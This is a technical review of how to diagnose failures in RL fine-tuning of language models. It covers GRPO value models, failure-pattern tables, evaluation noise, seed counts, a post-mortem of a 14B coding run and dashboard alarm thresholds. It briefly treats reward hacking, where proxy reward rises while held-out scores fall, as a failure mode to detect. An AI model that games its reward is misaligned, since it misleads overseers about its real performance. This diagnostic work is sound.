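The MiniCPM RL Team added a value model to GRPO in *JustRL II*, a recipe for training a 2-billion-parameter model on responses of up to 128,000 tokens. Its baseline used eight rollouts per prompt and dynamic sampling. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61% to 74% in 150 steps, then stayed level for another 250. Dynamic sampling discarded 55% to 70% of the groups. Responses averaged up to 50,000 tokens, so discarding a single group could waste 400,000 tokens.

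The discarded groups alone can't explain the plateau, because their share was just as high while accuracy was rising. Later in the run, responses grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from about 1% to 6–8%. The team also blames the plateau on faulty labels and on giving every token in a response the same advantage.

The new recipe reached 81% by step 334. The team labels the two runs as using the same data and compute, but also says that the baseline trained on the original problems and that the new recipe included a data clean-up. Cleaner data may therefore explain some of the 7-point gain.

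Value models are hard to train well. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), many practitioners switched to methods such as GRPO because of this difficulty and the compute that value models require. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues propose AsyPPO, which reduces the compute by using several small value models, each trained on a separate share of the prompts. OpenBMB's *JustRL-II Base Model* provides the starting checkpoint for testing the JustRL II result, although a small budget would probably require much shorter responses.

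## Telling the failures apart in a live run

By the time someone notices a broken run, most failures look alike. The reward is low, the KL to the reference model is high, and all the rollouts in a group get the same score. The best evidence comes from the steps around where the first metric left its normal range, before one failure has caused others.

### Joint patterns

The table describes each failure near its onset. An arrow marks a rise or fall, a dash means little change, and ± means the curve can rise or fall. Reward variance is the spread of rewards within a group.

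| Likely cause | Proxy reward | Held-out score | Length | KL to reference | Entropy | Reward variance | Sampler-trainer gap | Closest look-alike | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy learning | ↑ | ↑ | ± | ↑ steadily | ↓ slowly | ± | – | Early reward hacking | Read the highest-scoring responses |
| Reward hacking | ↑ | ↓ | ± | ↑ | ± | ± | – | Faulty evaluation | Rescore old rollouts with a second scorer |
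| Faulty evaluation | ↑ | Low from the first check | ± | ↑ steadily | ↓ slowly | ± | – | Reward hacking | Run training prompts through the evaluation code |
| Length exploitation | ↑ or – | – | ↑ | ± | ± | ± | – | Useful longer reasoning | Measure accuracy under several token caps |
| Truncation | ↓ | ↓ | ↑, then flat near the cap | ± | ± | ± | – | Lost ability | Regenerate truncated responses with twice the cap |
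| Faulty parser | 0 from the start | 0 if it uses the same parser | – | – | – | 0 | – | Task too hard | Grade zero-reward responses by hand |
| Prompts too hard or too easy | – | – | – | – | – | Near 0 | – | Entropy collapse | Count the distinct answers in each group |
| Entropy collapse | – | – | ± | ↑ | ↓ towards 0 | ↓ | – | Useful sharpening | Compare pass@8 at an early and a late checkpoint |
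| Entropy explosion | ↓ | ↓ | ± | ↑ | ↑ | ± | ↑ | Oversized updates | Rerun without the entropy bonus |
| Oversized updates | ↓ | ↓ | ± | ↑ sharply | ± | ± | ↑ late | Sampler-trainer mismatch | Rerun with matched engines |
| Sampler-trainer mismatch | ↓ | ↓ | ± | ± | ± | ± | ↑ early | Oversized updates | Rerun with matched engines |

The held-out column is useful only if the held-out score is trustworthy. If the same faulty verifier produces both that score and the reward, reward hacking gives the same curves as healthy learning, as in the digit-substitution puzzle.

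A faulty evaluation often shows up as format errors. When these errors are common in evaluation but absent in training, Verma suspects that the two use different chat templates (the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's). The policy then gets its test questions in a format it never saw in training.

Entropy is hard to compare at the same step between runs that learn at different speeds, because the faster run often has lower entropy. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) compares runs at equal training scores instead. At comparable scores, entropy collapsed later with the paper's method, which reuses old rollouts, than with ordinary GRPO.

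### The order of tests

Published guides differ on whether to check the evaluation or the reward first. WalkingLabs' *Appendix A*, a debugging guide for RL, checks the environment and data, then the evaluation, the reward and finally the algorithm. Verma checks the reward before the evaluation. Checking the evaluation first makes more sense, because Verma's test for a bad reward is whether the task score falls while the training reward rises, and that only works if the task score is right.

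Both guides leave the algorithm's settings until late, which also suits a small budget. Ordered by cost, the tests are:

1. Read samples.
2. Check the parser and the truncation rate.
3. Repeat the trainer's calculations on a saved batch.
4. Rescore old rollouts with a second scorer.
5. Rerun from the last good checkpoint with one change.

The search can stop once a test explains all the unusual curves.

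**Reading samples.** WalkingLabs recommends reading high-reward, low-reward and random samples. High-reward samples expose exploits, and low-reward ones expose grading errors. Random samples show what the policy usually writes. Printing the raw tokens and marking the ones that count towards the loss also helps. For example, if an agent recites its search results, the loss may include the search tool's output.

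**Parser and truncation.** Grading 50 zero-reward responses by hand can reveal correct answers that the parser rejected, and it takes no GPU time. If none of the 50 deserved a reward, the share of zero-reward responses that were wrongly failed is probably below 6%. Truncated responses need a separate count, since the parser may be right to find no answer in them.

A useful saved batch contains the token IDs, loss mask, rewards and advantages, along with each token's log-probability under the sampler, the trainer and the reference policy. For 512 responses of 1,000 tokens, the file takes up about 9 MB, so a run can save one every ten steps. Anyone can then recompute the rewards and advantages, repeat the checks made before the first update, and take one gradient step on a copy of the model. That step should make rewarded responses more likely on average. For PPO, WalkingLabs suggests freezing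 the policy and training only the value model on a fixed batch. If the value model can't fit even that batch, the advantages computed from it are unreliable.

The same tokens can also be used to measure how far later checkpoints have moved. A plain average of the changes in log-probability can hide movement, because +0.5 on one token cancels −0.5 on another. Park and Chang average the squared changes to decide which old groups are still close enough to the current policy to reuse, and this measure also works for diagnosis.

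A second scorer can rescore saved responses without generating new ones, so five batches of 512 take 2,560 judge calls. The prompts differ between batches, and an easy batch will raise both scores, so the gap between the two scorers is more informative than either score alone. If the gap starts to widen between steps 200 and 250, the responses from those steps are the ones to read.

A rerun that tests a change should start from a checkpoint saved before the first curve left its normal range, which may be well before the reward fell. Restarting also changes the random samples, and that alone can prevent a failure, so the rerun needs a control that starts from the same checkpoint without the change.

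When reward falls, KL spikes and the clipped fraction stays at 0.5, WalkingLabs recommends rolling back, lowering the learning rate, making fewer passes over each batch and stopping updates at a target KL. Making all these changes at once is a reasonable way to save the run, but finding the cause requires a separate rerun for each change.

A checkpoint from before the failure is useful only if it hasn't been deleted. Verma recommends keeping only the last two checkpoints so that the disk doesn't fill up. If a run saves every ten steps and nobody notices the failure for 30 steps, both remaining checkpoints come from after it began. He also recommends copying checkpoints to other storage, which solves the problem if the copies aren't deleted on the same schedule.

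### Evaluation noise and seeds

If a policy answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a score of 40%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 36} = 0.082$ on 36 questions and 0.022 on 500. The last column of the table is for two hypothetical checkpoints with true accuracies of 40% and 45%, each answering its own random set of questions.

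| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval around 40% | Chance that the worse checkpoint scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.2 points | 24% to 56% | About 33% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 36% to 44% | About 5% |

Verma ran into this problem with his search agent. He chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, and the Clip-Cov run looked best at step 750.

| Dataset | About 36 questions | 500 questions |
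|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 41.7% | 35.0% |

The first TriviaQA score was 24 correct answers out of 36, where an accuracy of 55.6% would give 20 on average. The first NQ score was 15 correct, where 12 or 13 would be expected. Both drops are within sampling error, and picking the checkpoint for its high scores made a drop more likely. With 500 questions, some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks, but the Clip-Cov run was still the best of the five versions.

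Testing every checkpoint on the same questions reduces the noise in comparisons between them. Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 100 of 500 questions, with the newer one right on 62 of those and the older one on 38. The newer one leads by 24 questions, or 4.8 points. Only the disagreements contribute noise, so the standard error of the lead is about 2.0 points, and the lead is clear. If each checkpoint had been tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, and the same lead would be doubtful.

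The evaluation procedure has to stay fixed as well. Verma's two 500-question evaluations gave averages almost 8 points apart for the same agent. If each average covers six datasets, its standard error is below 1 point, so sampling error can't explain the gap. He lists the test split, the tool description, the answer extraction, the checkpoint and the search index as possible causes, none of which a confidence interval accounts for.

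A fixed set also becomes less useful if people keep using it to choose settings. WalkingLabs recommends using a development set for those choices and keeping a private test set that people rarely use.

More questions give a better estimate of one trained policy, but they can't show whether the same recipe would work again. That takes several training seeds. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of seeds per version:

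$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score between seeds, and $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With his $\sigma$ of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 98. In one table caption he calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but the standard error of the difference would then be 4.1 points.

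Few small projects can run 16 seeds, but a collapse is a much larger effect than a 5-point gain, so it takes fewer seeds to detect. Suppose all three control runs collapse and none of the three runs with the fix do. If the fix did nothing and three of the six runs were going to collapse anyway, that split would occur by chance one time in 20. With two runs of each kind, the equivalent split would occur one time in six. Three seeds per condition are therefore a reasonable minimum for claiming that a change prevents a failure.

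### Post-mortem of a 14B coding run

Verma trained Qwen3-14B to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests. The model worked by running shell commands and got a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. The first run, SW1, used GRPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the usual 20% clipping limits in both directions. It updated all the model's weights and had no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

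Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats. Reward variance disappeared, the KL to reference spiked, and the responses became identical, each about four tokens long. This pattern matches entropy collapse in the table of joint patterns, because the responses would still vary if the task were just too hard.

In his post-mortem, Verma attributes the entropy collapse to symmetric clipping. He argues that the upper limit kept good tokens from becoming more likely, so the policy narrowed to one response. If so, the next run, SW2, should have raised only the upper limit. Instead, it added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty of 0.001. Entropy oscillated but no longer collapsed.

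One chapter of his book describes each version in the series as changing exactly one thing. But a later chapter calls SW2 a bundle of fixes, which matches the list of changes.

| Run | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW2 | Clip-Cov; KL penalty | Entropy held |
| SW3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty; different learning rate | Entropy stable, reward declined |
| SW4 | Different loss averaging; partial rewards | First stable reward, then overfitting |
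| SW5 | More training problems; constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | Lower, decaying learning rate; stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty; limit of ten turns | Stable to step 146, but hardly any more bugs solved |

The evidence doesn't support singling out symmetric clipping as the cause of the collapse. The changes listed for SW2 don't include a higher upper clipping limit. If the limits stayed the same, entropy held under symmetric clipping, so symmetric clipping alone wasn't enough to cause the collapse, though it may have contributed. Verma's 4B search agent still collapsed with a higher upper limit, but later.

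The KL penalty could explain the recovery just as well as Clip-Cov. Verma's template for recording runs puts the KL penalty in the reward. If SW2 did the same, failed attempts no longer all earned the same reward, and GRPO's rescaling turned their small differences in KL into full-sized advantages. In every group where all attempts failed, the policy would learn to stay closer to the reference, which had much higher entropy. A coefficient of 0.001 would then have a much stronger effect than its size suggests.

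Verma suggests that the policy settled on short, safe four-token responses because it couldn't solve the task, but a short failure earned the same 0 as a long one, so the reward didn't favour short failures. Four tokens can hardly fix a bug, so such a response should never have had a positive advantage. Oversized updates or a code error could have produced this behaviour, and the first step would be to print the four tokens and their loss mask. The learning rate is also worth checking, since Verma's remedies for entropy collapse include a smaller one.

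Separating these causes would take fairly little compute because the collapse took only 30 steps. Five versions could start from the original model: an unchanged control, one with an upper limit of 28%, one with Clip-Cov, one with the KL penalty and one with a lower learning rate. With three seeds each, that is 450 steps, about three times the length of SW6. A test of symmetric clipping alone needs only the control and the version with the higher limit, which is 180 steps.

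The explanation for SW5 has the same weakness. Verma blames its constant learning rate, but SW5 also had more training problems, and SW6 changed several settings at once. He also uses SW5 as his example of a late collapse after about 80 stable steps, although his log shows it collapsing at steps 18 to 22.

### Alarm thresholds in published guides

*The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) gives many alarm limits for dashboard curves, and Verma and WalkingLabs add others, but few of these limits come with data.

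| Alarm | Proposed by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| KL above 0.5 (warning) or 1.0 (stop) | von Csefalvay | His own experience; no unit |
| KL above about 0.5 | Verma | A suggested starting point; no unit |
| KL above twice its target | WalkingLabs | No data, but adapts to the run's target |
| Clipped fraction above 30% or 40% | von Csefalvay; WalkingLabs | No data |
| Clipped fraction below 1% | von Csefalvay | Contradicted by healthy runs |
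| Average importance ratio above 2 or below 0.5 | von Csefalvay | A poor measure of drift |
| Entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps | Verma | Fits some of his collapses; an entropy rule also stopped a good run |
| Average length 30% from its starting value | von Csefalvay | No data; useful reasoning can exceed it |
| More than 20% of responses truncated | von Csefalvay | No data; probably too late |
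| Search agent takes 1.5 times its usual number of turns | Verma | His own failed runs |

The KL limits are the riskiest to copy, because their meaning depends on whether the KL is per token or per response. Von Csefalvay's example code applies the same limit to whichever KL metric the trainer logs, including the KL to the reference model and the approximate KL since sampling. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-2 to a KL of 6 and 10 nats per response, so a limit of 1.0 nats per response would have stopped both runs.

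The approximate KL or the largest importance ratios are better signs of an oversized update than the average ratio. For tokens sampled from the old policy, the average ratio has an expected value of 1 however far the new policy has moved. For example, if two tokens go from 50% each to 90% and 10%, their ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which average to 1. An average far from 1 usually means that a few extreme tokens dominate the batch or that the recorded probabilities are wrong.

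A low clipped fraction is often harmless and is normal in runs that make one update per batch. In Hugging Face's replay of the GPT-2 code, a 1% minimum would have flagged the gentler optimizer (0.46%), and neither upper limit would have flagged the more aggressive one (2.0%).

Verma reports a false alarm from an entropy rule. He stopped a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts run at around step 50 because its entropy was too low, and later resumed it.

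| Step | Validation score |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.508 |
| 50 | 0.586 |
| 60 | 0.645 |
| 70 | 0.653 |
| 80 | 0.652 |

An entropy floor can also miss a failure. When SW6 stopped, its entropy was 0.296 nats, nearly three times the 0.10 floor, but its average reward had not risen since step 16.

Verma's later monitor stops a run immediately if any values stop being finite, importance ratios explode, or format errors appear only in evaluation. Low entropy stops a run only if reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score has stopped improving. This should prevent false alarms like the one above, although he doesn't report how often the combined rule is right. The rule can also react too late. SW1 collapsed in 30 steps, so a run that measures its held-out score every 50 steps could finish collapsing before the next score was available. A low-entropy warning should therefore trigger a checkpoint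 and a held-out evaluation immediately.

The guides also differ on how long to wait. Verma writes that training curves usually show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks, but in a set of failed search-agent runs, the number of turns jumped only about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma also advises tolerating 50 to 100 flat steps, because reward can lag behind real progress. An operator can follow both pieces of advice by saving a checkpoint and inspecting the run when a warning appears, without stopping it. If the run then fails, the policy can be restored from the checkpoint, and waiting has wasted only some compute.

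When entropy falls, WalkingLabs suggests an entropy bonus, among other remedies. Verma argues that no setting of a fixed bonus is stable, yet his catalogue of failures recommends a fixed bonus of 0.001. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a bonus of that size had little effect.

Alarm limits measured on one's own runs are better than limits copied from elsewhere. Two or three healthy seeds show the normal range of each curve at each stage of training, and old failed runs show whether an alarm would have come in time. Even good limits will produce false alarms. If seven curves are each checked 100 times per run, with a 1% false-alarm rate per check, a healthy run would trigger about seven. Requiring several consecutive readings outside the range reduces that number. It makes sense to stop a run at once if its numbers are no longer finite or its text has become incoherent, but most other alarms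 can wait for a held-out evaluation.
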